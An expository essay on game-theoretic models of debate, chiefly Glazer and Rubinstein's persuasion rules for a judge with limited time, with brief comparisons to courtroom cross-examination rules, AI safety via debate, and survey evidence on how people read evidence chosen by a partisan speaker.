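# Restricting Rebuttals to Arguments Related to the Opening Claim

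## What it means to restrict a rebuttal

A rebuttal is an argument one side in a dispute gives in answer to the other side's argument. Many settings where two parties argue before a third have rules about which rebuttals count. In American federal courts, a lawyer questioning the other side's witness generally has to keep to topics the witness has already covered. AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems in which two of them argue before a human judge. In some designs, a debater has to point to the particular step of the opponent's argument that is false. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a more abstract case. It shows that, in a small model of debate, a judge with little time makes the fewest mistakes if only certain replies can defeat a given argument. Which replies those are depends on the argument, even when all the possible replies carry the same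 amount of information.

One could say that under all three rules a rebuttal has to be "related" to what it answers, but both "has to" and "related" mean something different in each rule.

### Five surveyors and time for two

Suppose a builder has put up a row of five houses and the buyer refuses to pay. Under their contract, the buyer must pay if most of the houses are sound. Five surveyors have each inspected a different house. The builder and the buyer have read all five reports, but the judge has read none. She has time to hear two surveyors, so the builder will call one and then the buyer will call another. The builder calls the surveyor of house 1, who shows that it is sound. The buyer knows that houses 2 and 4 are defective. Should he call the surveyor of house 2 or the surveyor of house 4?

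The choice seems to make no difference. Either way, the judge will have heard about one sound house and one defective house, with three unknown. The builder needs at least two of those three to be sound. If each is as likely to be sound as not, the chance of that is one half, which is the same chance the judge would have given the builder before anyone spoke.

A blanket policy does not help her much. If any report of a defect is enough to beat the builder, the buyer wins unless all five houses are sound. If no report is enough, the builder wins unless all five are defective. Each policy gives the wrong answer in 15 of the 32 possible combinations of sound and defective houses, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

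So the judge needs a rule under which some replies defeat the builder's evidence and others do not. Suppose she announces in advance that a builder who calls the surveyor of house 1 will lose only if the buyer can show that house 2 is defective. The buyer then wins by showing that house 2 is defective but not by showing that house 4 is, although the judge would learn equally much from either report about how many houses are sound. The rule also gives the builder a reason not to open with house 1 if house 2 is defective, because he knows how the buyer will reply.

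All of this follows from the shortage of time. If the judge had time to hear three surveyors, she could ask the builder to show her three sound houses, rule for him if he did, and never be wrong. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, an expository note on the same model, Glazer and Rubinstein argue that the shortage is realistic because making an argument often takes more than stating it. Parties to a court case have to bring witnesses, and scientists in a dispute may have to explain why a finding supports their hypothesis. Both take up time and the judge's attention.

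### The model

The model's terms apply exactly to the surveyors' case. The *judge* is the uninformed person who hears both speakers and decides (Glazer and Rubinstein say "listener"). The *opening* is the first speaker's argument, and the *reply* is the second speaker's answer to it. An *aspect* is one of the five facts on which the right decision depends, and each aspect favours one side or the other. In the surveyors' case, each aspect is the condition of one house.

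A *state* is a full list of which side each aspect favours. In the state (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), aspects 1, 2 and 5 favour speaker 1, while aspects 3 and 4 favour speaker 2. Five aspects with two possible values each give 32 states, all equally likely. In every state the right decision is the one that at least three aspects support. Five is the smallest number that makes the problem interesting. With three aspects, as Glazer and Rubinstein point out, the judge does best by letting one speaker talk and asking for two favourable aspects, which make a majority.

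The *persuasion rule* is the judge's policy towards replies. It is a function F that assigns to each opening i a set of aspects F(i), the *winning replies* to i. Speaker 2 wins with the reply j if and only if j belongs to F(i). If F(i) is empty, the opening i always succeeds.

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, aspect 2 defeats an opening with aspect 1, aspect 3 defeats an opening with aspect 2, aspect 4 defeats an opening with aspect 3, and aspect 5 defeats an opening with aspect 4. A speaker who opens with aspect 5 always loses. In the state (1, 2, 1, 2, 2), aspects 1 and 3 support speaker 1, and aspects 2, 4 and 5 support speaker 2. If speaker 1 opens with aspect 1, speaker 2 wins by answering with aspect 2, and if speaker 1 opens with aspect 3, speaker 2 wins by answering with aspect 4. The judge therefore sides with speaker 2, which is correct because more aspects support him.

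In (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), speaker 1 opens with aspect 1. Speaker 2 could win only by replying with aspect 2, which he cannot use because it favours speaker 1. Speaker 1 therefore wins with only two of the five aspects in his favour. A state like this, in which best play by both speakers leads the judge to the wrong decision, is called a *mistake*. The rule can also fail in the other direction. In (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), speaker 1 has three aspects in his favour but loses, because aspect 2 defeats aspect 1, aspect 4 defeats aspect 3, and he cannot win with aspect 5 under the rule. The rule makes five mistakes in total, compared with three for the best rules.

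In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, the computer scientists Chevaleyre and Maudet name the two directions of error. A minority error gives victory to a speaker whom most aspects do not support, and a majority error denies it to a speaker whom most aspects do support. Any minority error for one speaker is a majority error for the other, so the number of mistakes is the same whichever label is used. The labels still help show whom a rule favours. The example rule makes four mistakes in favour of speaker 1 and one against him, so it favours him overall.

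The model needs several assumptions, and most of the arguments about how far its result travels turn on one of them.

- Both speakers know the state completely. The judge knows only that the 32 states are equally likely.
- Speakers cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein offer two readings of this: people may hate lying or fear that somebody will catch them, or else an argument may consist of hard evidence that settles the matter beyond doubt.
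- Each speaker cites only aspects in his own favour. The builder cannot gain credit by conceding that house 3 has a bad roof.
- Speakers can do nothing except cite aspects, one each. A speaker who cites nothing in his turn loses.
- The aspects are independent of each other and carry equal weight. Learning that house 1 is sound tells the judge nothing directly about house 2.
- All mistakes are equally bad. Ruling against a speaker whom all five aspects support counts the same as ruling against one whom three support, though Glazer and Rubinstein grant that the former often feels worse.
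- The judge follows the persuasion rule. She is not a player who tries to outguess the speakers after they have spoken.

Glazer and Rubinstein intend the model as a case simple enough to solve completely, in which equally informative replies still deserve unequal treatment. They do not claim that it is realistic, and they say explicitly that they are not offering a general theory of debate.

### Three meanings of "related"

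In ordinary speech, a related reply is about the same thing as the statement it answers, and the law of evidence uses a version of that meaning. The side that calls a witness questions the witness first, in direct examination, and the other side follows with cross-examination. Rule 611(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits cross-examination to the subject matter of the direct examination and matters affecting the witness's credibility. If the builder's lawyer asks a surveyor about the roof of house 1, the buyer's lawyer may ask how closely the surveyor looked at the roof, or whether he is the builder's cousin. A question about an unrelated quarrel over the driveway falls outside those limits, unless the court allows it.

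In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a "related" rebuttal cannot mean one that answers the point the first speaker made, because no such answer exists. When the builder cites house 1, he proves that house 1 is sound. The buyer cannot lie and can cite only houses that favour him, so he cannot cite house 1. Glazer and Rubinstein similarly note that when both speakers talk at once, a persuasion rule need not cover the case in which they cite the same aspect, since one aspect cannot favour both of them.

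A winning reply is therefore always evidence about some *other* aspect, and the persuasion rule ties it to the opening. Suppose the builder opens by showing that house 1 is sound, and the only reply that defeats him is showing that house 2 is defective. He is then sure to win only if house 2 is sound as well, so his opening amounts to a claim that both houses are sound. He proves the claim for house 1 but asserts it without proof for house 2, and a buyer who shows that house 2 is defective refutes the unproven part.

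The rule's accuracy doesn't depend on distance along the street. If the judge renumbered the houses at random and applied the same rule to the new numbers, house 1 might count as support for house 4, but the judge would make exactly as many mistakes. Using neighbouring houses does make the rule easier to state and remember.

If a speaker may make a claim without proving it, the other speaker can deny it directly. In one debate that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, speaker 1 names three aspects that he says favour him, and speaker 2 wins if and only if he can prove that one of the three favours speaker 2 instead. This debate never produces a mistake. If at least three aspects favour speaker 1, he can list three truthfully and speaker 2 has no answer. If fewer than three do, any list of three must contain a false entry, and speaker 2 can prove it false. The debate takes two moves and requires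 proof of at most one aspect. Glazer and Rubinstein set this design aside because they wanted to study how one piece of evidence answers another, but it shows how much of their problem comes from allowing speakers only to present proof.

AI debate uses a third meaning of "related", close to this last variant, in which the opening has several unproven components and the reply has to contest one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it with the task of counting primes. A debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob has to say which. Suppose she claims 26 primes below 100, with 15 of them below 50. The true figures are 25 and 15, so Bob says that the upper half is wrong, and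 they then argue only about that half. Bob is disputing part of the count that Alice gave, whereas the buyer in the surveyors' case brings new evidence about a house that the builder never mentioned.

### Forbidding a reply and giving it no force

A restriction can forbid a reply, or it can allow the reply but give it no effect on the decision. Glazer and Rubinstein separate the two by defining every debate by its procedural rules and its persuasion rule. The procedural rules set the order of speaking and the kind of argument each speaker may raise, and the persuasion rule determines which decision follows from what the speakers have said. Forbidding a reply changes the procedural rules, while giving it no effect changes only the persuasion rule.

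The model restricts only which replies can change the ruling. The buyer can still call the surveyor of house 4, and the judge will listen to the surveyor and accept that house 4 is defective, but will still rule for the builder.

Under Rule 611(b), if a question on cross-examination goes outside the permitted subjects, the other side can object, and if the court upholds the objection, the witness does not answer. But a lawyer who asks only permitted questions can still lose the case. In the model, by contrast, a reply that belongs to the set F(i) wins by definition.

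Irving and colleagues give another example of a reply without force, in everyday language. Two debaters advise somebody on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice should then find a fault in Bali, for instance that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. She may say "Hawaii" instead, but Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she has not rebutted it. They concede that this is an unnatural way to treat a human conversation, in which people learn from each other and change their minds for good reasons. They defend it by assuming fully trained debaters, each of whom already uses the best argument available. Without that assumption, the policy has an obvious drawback, since it punishes a debater who honestly notices a better answer halfway through.

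In the surveyors' model, the two kinds of restriction produce the same winner. Suppose the judge banned every losing reply instead of hearing it. A buyer with a winning reply would still give it. A buyer without one would have to stay silent, and he would still lose because a silent speaker loses. The judge would not learn about house 4, but she would not have acted on that information anyway. This equivalence depends on the rule that silence loses. In a courtroom, by contrast, a lawyer whose question the court disallows can ask a different one.

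Restricting rebuttals changes who has to separate relevant replies from irrelevant ones, and when. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) sets out a general framework in which the protocol determines which arguments are legal at each point, and separate components determine how the finished debate turns into a result. In the simple debates it analyses, the protocol bans only citing a feature of the world that a debater has already revealed. Every other reply is legal, and its effect depends on how it changes the beliefs of a judge who updates them correctly but has time for only a fixed number of pieces of evidence.

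Kovařík and Carey also observe that a designer can automatically prohibit repeating a particular string of text, but has to rely on the judge to prohibit making the same point in new words. A ban on unrelated replies has the same problem. A clerk with a list could enforce it if the arguments are labelled, as the five houses are, but if they are written in ordinary sentences, somebody has to read and understand a reply before ruling it off the subject. If the judge has to do this, the ban saves none of her limited time.

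## How limiting replies reduces a judge's errors

A judge who lets any reply defeat speaker 1 gives the wrong answer in 15 of the 32 states, always against speaker 1. A judge who lets no reply defeat him is also wrong in 15 states, always in his favour.

Using the same list of winning replies for every opening does somewhat better. Suppose the buyer wins if and only if he shows that house 1 or house 2 is defective. The builder then wins exactly when both are sound. He gets one victory he does not deserve, when only houses 1 and 2 are sound, and misses nine of the 16 he deserves, so the judge makes ten mistakes. Listing house 1 alone also gives ten, and listing three or four houses gives more. The judge can make fewer than ten mistakes only if the winning replies depend on the opening.

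### A table with three mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein give a persuasion rule that makes only three mistakes. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Opening | Winning replies | The opening succeeds if all of these favour speaker 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

In the state (2, 1, 1, 2, 1), aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour speaker 1. If he opens with aspect 3, speaker 2 answers with aspect 4 and wins. If he opens with aspect 5, speaker 2 can win with either aspect 1 or aspect 4. But if he opens with aspect 2, speaker 2 can win only by answering with aspect 3 or aspect 5, and both favour speaker 1. So speaker 1 opens with aspect 2 and wins, which is the correct result. He can choose the right opening because he knows the state and the table.

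If aspect 3 favors speaker 2 instead of speaker 1, the profile becomes (2, 1, 2, 2, 1). Speaker 2 can now answer aspect 2 with aspect 3, and he can still answer aspect 5 with aspect 1 or 4. Speaker 1 has no good opening and loses, which is again correct.

The table fails in these three states:

- In (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), speaker 1 wins by opening with aspect 1, as he did under the earlier example rule.
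- In (2, 2, 1, 1, 2), he opens with aspect 3 and wins in the same way, because only aspect 4 would defeat it.
- In (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), he has three aspects and loses. Aspect 2 defeats aspect 1, and aspect 4 defeats both aspect 3 and aspect 5.

The judge therefore errs in about 9% of states, compared with 47% under either blanket policy. According to the blog post *More on Glazer and Rubinstein on debates* (2011), the table lets speaker 2 win after only eight of the twenty possible combinations of an opening and a reply. He still wins in 15 of the 32 states, because he picks his reply after hearing the opening and needs only one that wins.

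### Five openings for ten majorities

Each opening in the table is a compound claim, like the builder's claim about houses 1 and 2. Opening with aspect 2 means claiming that aspects 2, 3 and 5 all favour speaker 1, which a single fact can refute. Speaker 2 will produce aspect 3 or aspect 5 if either favours him, so if he produces neither, the whole claim is true. The judge can therefore rely on a claim about three aspects after hearing only two arguments.

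This reading also explains why the table mixes short claims with long ones. At least three of the five aspects favour speaker 1 if and only if some trio of aspects all favour him. There are ten such possible trios, and if speaker 1 could make a separate claim for each, the judge would never be wrong. But he has only five openings, each with one claim. If all five claims were about trios, he would have no way to win in five of the ten narrow majorities, the states where exactly three aspects favour him.

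A claim about two aspects is true in more cases. The claim that aspects 1 and 2 favour speaker 1 is true in three narrow majorities, since the third favourable aspect can be 3, 4 or 5. It is also true when only aspects 1 and 2 favour him, so the judge accepts one undeserved victory in return for three deserved ones.

The table uses two such pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which together cover six narrow majorities. The other three openings cover one more each, for a total of nine, which leaves only the trio {1, 3, 5} uncovered. The three mistakes are the two pairs and this trio.

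If the mistakes arise because speaker 1 has too few openings, giving him more should remove the mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant that supports this, although they do not explain it in these terms. Speakers still cannot lie, but speaker 1 may open by either claiming an aspect for himself or conceding one to speaker 2, which gives him ten possible openings. Imagine the aspects in a ring, with aspect 1 following aspect 5. If speaker 1 claims an aspect, speaker 2 has to show that one of the next two aspects favours him. If speaker 1 concedes aspect 4, speaker 2 has to show that aspect 3, 5 or 1 favours him, and the other concessions follow the same pattern. The five claims cover the five trios of consecutive aspects and the five concessions cover the other five trios, so this debate produces no mistakes.

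### Why no table does better

Counting the effects each kind of claim can have is enough to show that three errors is the minimum when speaker 1 can only cite aspects in his favour.

If no reply can defeat an opening claim about one aspect, speaker 1 wins when only that aspect favours him and in the four states where only that aspect and one other do. The judge makes at least these five mistakes, so a good table has no such opening.

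Every claim must then involve at least two aspects. A claim about two aspects causes one undeserved victory and covers three narrow majorities. A claim about three aspects causes no undeserved victory and covers one narrow majority. A claim about four or five aspects covers none. The results depend on how many different pairs the table uses:

| Pairs among the five claims | Undeserved wins for speaker 1 | Narrow majorities covered, at most | Undeserved losses, at least | Mistakes, at least |
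|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 10 | 0 | 4 or 5 |

The entry for three pairs is 8 rather than 9 because any three pairs drawn from five aspects must include at least two that share an aspect. The trio formed by joining those two pairs is counted twice, so the three pairs cover at most eight narrow majorities.

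The total number of errors is never below three. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this with the same kind of count, and they point out in their later note that the table above is not the only optimal one.

A small change to the table gives three mistakes by the other route, with three pairs. Suppose aspect 1 is the only winning reply to aspect 5, so that speaker 1 opens with aspect 5 to claim only that aspects 1 and 5 both favour him. He then wins in (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), which corrects the one mistake against him, but he also wins in (1, 2, 2, 2, 1), where he should lose. The mistakes are now (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 2, 1), and all three favour speaker 1.

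A judge therefore has some choice about which errors to make. With three mistakes in total, at least two must favour the speaker who opens. To have none in his favour, she must use trios only and accept five mistakes against him. She can also change who opens. If she particularly wants to avoid making a buyer pay for a row of mostly defective houses, she can ask the buyer to open and apply the altered table to him. Every mistake then favours the buyer, and the total stays at three.

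The minimum depends on counting all mistakes equally, but both tables would still be optimal if the judge thought it worse to rule against a speaker favoured by four or five aspects than against one favoured by three. This is because both tables give the wrong ruling only when the aspects split three to two.

### One speaker, or both at once

The judge could instead let the builder call both surveyors and not hear the buyer at all. If she rules for the builder whenever he shows her two sound houses, she makes ten mistakes, one for each state with exactly two sound houses. If she also requires the two houses to be neighbours in the row, she makes five.

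Glazer and Rubinstein show that her best rule with one speaker is to divide the houses into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and ask for two sound houses from the same group. A builder who deserves to win has at least three sound houses, and two of them must be in the same group, so that builder can always win. She makes a mistake only when exactly two houses are sound and both are in the same group, which happens in four states: (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 1, 1).

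By the same count as in the previous proof, the judge makes at least four mistakes. Each pair of houses that the judge accepts causes one mistake, so accepting four or more pairs causes at least four. Three pairs cover at most eight narrow majorities and leave at least two uncovered, which makes at least five mistakes in total. Accepting fewer pairs causes even more mistakes.

Comparing this rule with the altered table shows what the second speaker adds. With the groups relabelled as {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4}, the one-speaker rule accepts the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 5}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}. The altered table keeps three of these but replaces {2, 5} with two trios, {2, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}. The two rules give different results only in the state (2, 1, 2, 2, 1), where only aspects 2 and 5 favour speaker 1. Under the one-speaker rule he cites both and wins. Under the altered table he also needs aspect 3 or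 aspect 4, so he loses. With a second speaker, speaker 1 can make a case about three aspects by proving one and leaving the others open to challenge, which he could not do if he had to prove the whole case in two arguments.

A judge's errors depend on when the speakers choose their arguments, as well as on whether the judge hears both sides. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a debate in which both speakers choose at the same time. The aspects form a ring, and speaker 2 wins if and only if he cites a neighbour of the aspect that speaker 1 cites. In (1, 1, 2, 2, 2), speaker 1 can cite aspect 1 or aspect 2. Speaker 2 needs aspect 5 to defeat aspect 1 and aspect 3 to defeat aspect 2, but he doesn't know which one he will face. Each speaker's best strategy is to choose at random, and the judge gets the answer wrong half the time. This happens in ten states in total, so the judge makes five mistakes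 on average.

Glazer and Rubinstein state that five is the minimum for simultaneous debates, but this is slightly too high. Let speaker 2 win under the following conditions:

- against aspect 1, with any argument
- against aspect 2, with aspect 1 or 5
- against aspect 3, with aspect 1 or 4
- against aspect 4, with aspect 2
- against aspect 5, with aspect 3

The judge is then certain to be wrong in two states, (2, 1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 2, 1). She is wrong half the time in five more: (2, 1, 2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 1, 1). The total is 4.5. The published proof makes a slip in its final sum, as the formulas in the Glazer and Rubinstein preprint show. That sum counts each state in which the judge is certain to be wrong as one and a half mistakes, once as a coin toss and once as an error.

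The sequential debate is still better than any simultaneous one. In each of the twenty states where two or three aspects favour speaker 1, the judge is wrong at least half the time unless the speaker who deserves to win has an argument that beats everything the other could cite. Without such arguments, the judge would make at least ten mistakes across these states. An argument that beats two of the other side's possible arguments settles one state correctly, which reduces the total by half a mistake. An argument that beats three settles three states correctly and one wrongly, which reduces the total by one. An argument that beats all four always wins, and this alone causes five mistakes. A rule with fewer than five mistakes therefore can't include such an argument, so it avoids at most a third of a mistake for each combination of opposing arguments. There are twenty combinations, so it avoids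 at most 6⅔ mistakes and still makes at least 3⅓.

Blanchenay (2010) suggests in the lecture slides *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that taking turns makes it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" his opponent. This is true of the best sequential table, but taking turns does not have that effect automatically. If the speakers use the ring rule in turn, speaker 2 always knows which neighbour to look for, so he wins all ten of the states that used to be coin tosses. He deserves to win only five of them, so the judge still makes five mistakes. Moving second helps a speaker whether or not he is right. The best sequential table reduces the judge's errors because its winning replies are chosen with that advantage in mind.

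Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a mixed procedure, in which the judge hears one argument from speaker 1 and then chooses, based on that argument, which speaker gives the second. They report that the minimum number of errors is again three.

### When the order of speaking decides

Under what Glazer and Rubinstein call the Debate Consistency principle, arguments have fixed strengths. If the condition of house 1 is a stronger argument than the condition of house 3, it should win whether it comes first or second. Their 2001 version requires that if argument x wins when y is the reply, y must not win when x is the reply. Their later note gives a stricter version, which requires that for any two arguments, exactly one is a persuasive reply to the other.

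The optimal table violates both versions. If speaker 1 opens with aspect 1 and speaker 2 replies with aspect 3, speaker 1 wins, and speaker 1 still wins if the two aspects are swapped. The same is true of aspects 1 and 4, and of aspects 3 and 5. With aspects 4 and 5, speaker 2 wins in either order. In the remaining six pairs, the same aspect wins regardless of who argues it.

The violations look less strange if openings are read as compound claims. Opening with aspect 1 is a claim about aspects 1 and 2, and opening with aspect 3 is a claim about aspects 3 and 4. Evidence about aspect 3 does not contradict the first claim, and evidence about aspect 1 does not contradict the second. But opening with either aspect 4 or aspect 5 includes a claim about the other, so replying with evidence about that other aspect refutes the opening. A reply's force depends on whether it contradicts part of the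 opening claim, which can change with the aspect raised first.

Every optimal table breaks the principle. Such a table contains either two pairs and three trios or three pairs and two trios. A pair has one winning reply, because speaker 1 has already proved the other aspect in it, and a trio has two. The table therefore has either 2 + 6 = 8 or 3 + 4 = 7 winning replies. But five aspects form ten possible pairs, so at least two of these have no winning reply in either direction, and the first speaker wins whichever of the two aspects comes first.

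(The published proof counts something slightly different, the number of pairs of aspects that appear together in some claim, and says that it cannot exceed eight. For the table above it is nine. Counting winning replies, as here, gives the conclusion that Glazer and Rubinstein draw.)

An optimal table does not need a pair like 4 and 5, in which the second speaker always wins. In the altered table, aspect 5 still defeats aspect 4, but aspect 4 is no longer a winning reply to aspect 5. That pair is now consistent, and the number of mistakes is still three. Only the pairs in which the first speaker wins both times are unavoidable.

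The judge would make two more mistakes by insisting on consistency. Suppose the aspects are again arranged in a ring and each one loses to the next two, so that aspect 1 loses to 2 and 3, and aspect 2 loses to 3 and 4. Exactly one aspect in every pair now wins in both orders. All five claims are trios, so the judge makes five mistakes with this table, all against speaker 1.

No consistent table does better, because consistency requires at least ten winning replies, an average of two per opening. If only one opening has a single winning reply, some other opening must have at least three, which makes its claim too long to cover any narrow majority. The table then covers at most six of the ten narrow majorities and makes at least 4 + 1 = 5 mistakes. If two openings have a single winning reply, one of them must be the winning reply to the other, so their claims overlap and cover at most five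 narrow majorities. The other three openings need eight winning replies among them, so at most two can be trios, and the table makes at least 3 + 2 = 5 mistakes. With three single-reply openings, the other two cover nothing, and the table makes at least 2 + 3 = 5 mistakes. Four single-reply openings would leave too few winning replies for consistency.

### Unequal weights, correlated aspects and longer debates

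The proofs depend heavily on the symmetry of the five aspects. If house 1 were worth more than the other four together, the judge would need to hear only about house 1. If the aspects were correlated, a reply could be relevant in the ordinary sense. For example, if the same crew built houses 1 and 2, and either both are sound or both are defective, showing that house 1 is sound also proves that house 2 is sound. The buyer could then never answer that opening under the original table, so the judge would have to choose a different winning reply.

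Three arguments from one speaker can settle the five-aspect case, so longer debates matter only when there are more aspects. With seven aspects, four make a majority, and there are 35 ways for exactly four to favour speaker 1, but he has only seven openings. Chevaleyre and Maudet study larger numbers of aspects, but only for debates with one speaker, and leave the sequential case for later work. They find that asking for any k favourable aspects works badly until k is close to half the total.

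Kovařík and Carey analyse debates with many rounds. Once the two debaters have committed to different answers, one debater's best strategy is to push the judge's estimate as high as possible, and the other's is to push it as low as possible. However, their judge bases its estimate on the content of the evidence, not on a table that gives equally informative replies different effects.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) lets the judge choose a table that sets each speaker's probability of winning for every combination of arguments. The judge announces the table in advance, and both speakers then choose their arguments at the same time. The framework allows any list of possible situations with any probabilities, so aspects can be correlated, and a wrong decision can be worse in some situations than in others. A designer can also represent a longer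 exchange in this form by treating each speaker's complete plan as one argument, but the table may become enormous.

Neat results like the five-aspect table are hard to obtain in this general setting. Heckett and Conitzer show that a computer can efficiently calculate how often a given rule leads to a mistake, but deciding whether any rule avoids all mistakes is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also find cases in which a judge does better if she sometimes decides at random, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's persuasion rules always name a definite winner.

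The judge can do better when one side has much more evidence than the other. In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, a politician consults two economists about the effects of raising the minimum wage. One has 32 historical cases in his favour and the other has 8, but the politician can check only four from each. Both can produce four good cases, so she cannot learn much from seeing them. She therefore marks about 0.45% of each economist's possible sets of four at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. If both economists present marked sets, she picks the winner from a table that she also filled in at random. The economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the first is far more likely to have a marked set that beats whatever the other can offer. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that some rule of this kind picks the right economist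 at least 99.99% of the time.

The marks have nothing to do with the minimum wage. They work because the side with more evidence is more likely to have what the rule demands. That result assumes that each economist knows which cases the other could present. If they don't, the politician can rank all the possible submissions at random and favour the higher-ranked one, but the guarantee is weaker, because the error falls only in proportion to the ratio between the numbers of arguments available to the two sides. A ratio of 32 to 8 is also much larger than the ratio in the states that cause trouble in the five-aspect model, where the better-supported side leads by three to two.

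## What a judge infers from a reply that changes the subject

Suppose the judge has announced the optimal table, and the builder opens by showing that house 1 is sound. The buyer would win by showing that house 2 is defective, but he shows that house 4 is defective instead. The judge can conclude that house 2 is sound, even though the buyer's surveyor has said nothing about it, because the buyer would have shown that it was defective if he could.

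Glazer and Rubinstein call such a reply an admission, and use this to explain why one reply can be more persuasive than another with equally good evidence. The report on house 4 proves one defect, but giving it in this debate also concedes that house 2 is sound. The builder then needs only one of the remaining two houses to be sound. If the judge had found the same report by accident, the builder would still need two of the remaining three.

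### Inference without cooperation

The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners infer more from a remark than its words literally mean. Rubinstein gives an example in *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*. A traveler bound for London phones a friend there and asks whether the weather is stormy. The friend answers that it is not raining hard. That would also be true on a dry day, but the caller understands that it is raining a little, because a helpful friend would have mentioned it if the weather were dry.

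Grice called the assumption behind this inference the cooperative principle. The speaker and the listener share an interest in the conversation, so the listener can expect information that is true, relevant, detailed enough and simply stated.

A judge cannot assume that the buyer is cooperating, because the buyer wants to win whether or not he deserves to. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore argue in their later note that the cooperative principle makes no sense in a debate. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* takes a similar view of arguments in which each side will use partial, misleading or even false information to convince the other.

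The judge can still reason much as the caller does. The caller thinks his friend would have mentioned dry weather because the friend wants to help, and the judge thinks the buyer would have mentioned house 2 because he wants to win. She doesn't have to trust the buyer, but she has to know what he wants and what he can prove. She also needs him to prove what he says. If he could call a house defective without proof, he would always name house 2, and she would learn nothing.

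### The Tel Aviv surveys

Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they would find most persuasive. In one scenario, the student argues in public that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally solid evidence of improvement in four other cities but has time to present evidence from only one. Another group answered the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok.

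A third group had to argue that one television channel was better than another. An expert had written a report on each of the five weekdays, and both debaters had all five. The opponent cited Tuesday's report, and the student could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. In the scenario from the later note, a friend praises a band, especially the musician on the far left. The student wants to persuade another friend that the band is bad, and can criticise either the second or the fourth musician from the left.

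| Opening | Possible replies | Most popular reply | Share | Students | Share if they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | Manila, Mexico City, Cairo, Brussels | Manila | 50% | 38 | 25% |
| Amsterdam | The same four cities | Brussels | 78% | 62 | 25% |
| Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday | Wednesday | about 69% | 58 | 50% |
| Musician on the far left | The next musician, the fourth from the left | The next musician | about 66% | Not given | 50% |

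If students chose at random, the first three results would be rare, and even the weekday split would come up in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The fame of the cities doesn't explain the pattern either, since at most 21% of students chose Brussels against Bangkok. Glazer and Rubinstein report that the order of the two replies made no difference in the question about musicians.

A better alternative explanation is that students expected neighbouring cities to have similar trends. An audience that hears bad news from Bangkok might expect bad news from Manila, and evidence about Manila would correct that expectation. Manila would then be the best reply even if the audience did not treat a reply about another city as a concession. Glazer and Rubinstein included the weekday question to address this objection. The question weakens the objection but does not remove it, because students might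 also expect a channel's programmes on consecutive days to be similar.

The surveys also put students in the speaker's position. Their answers show what they thought would persuade somebody, but a student could choose Wednesday because it comes after Tuesday, or because a reply about a nearby day sounds more like an answer. None of the four questions put students in the judge's position, where they would have to say what they concluded about Wednesday after hearing about Thursday. The choices were hypothetical, and all the respondents were students at one university. Glazer and Rubinstein say that establishing the effect would take more experiments.

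Rubinstein later reported similar answers from a survey of about 600 students, of whom 51% chose Manila against Bangkok and 71% chose Brussels against Amsterdam. In an important change from the earlier wording, the student has already told the listener about having reports on all four cities, so the listener knows that the student could have cited Manila if the report on it was favourable.

Rubinstein also put people in the position of the listener. In one question, another player draws a card from each of two packs numbered 1 to 100 and wants to persuade the respondent that the two add up to more than 100. The player may show only one card, and shows a 59. If the player picked it at random, the other card is high enough 59% of the time. But if the player showed the higher of the two, the other card is between 1 and 59, and only 18 of those 59 numbers are high enough. Of more than 1,500 respondents,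 57% answered that the sum was not above 100. Rubinstein then changed the story so that the two people shared an interest and their phone call cut out after one had read out the 59. This time the great majority guessed that the sum was above 100.

Many people, then, do allow for a speaker's choice of evidence when they know he is trying to persuade them. But the card question doesn't test whether listeners draw the same inference when the pieces of evidence are equally good, as Wednesday's and Thursday's reports are, because a 59 is plainly a weaker card than an 80.

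Another of Rubinstein's survey questions presents a closer case, an exam with three questions on one page and two on the other. The candidate chooses two to answer, and the examiner wants to know whether he could answer at least three of the five. The best rule for one speaker, described in the last section, requires two favourable aspects from the same group, which here means two answers from the same page. Under that rule, a candidate who answers one question from each page admits that he could not answer two from either, so he knows at most two answers in total. Of 1,300 respondents, 28% found two answers from the longer page more convincing, 19% preferred one from each page, and more than half saw no difference.

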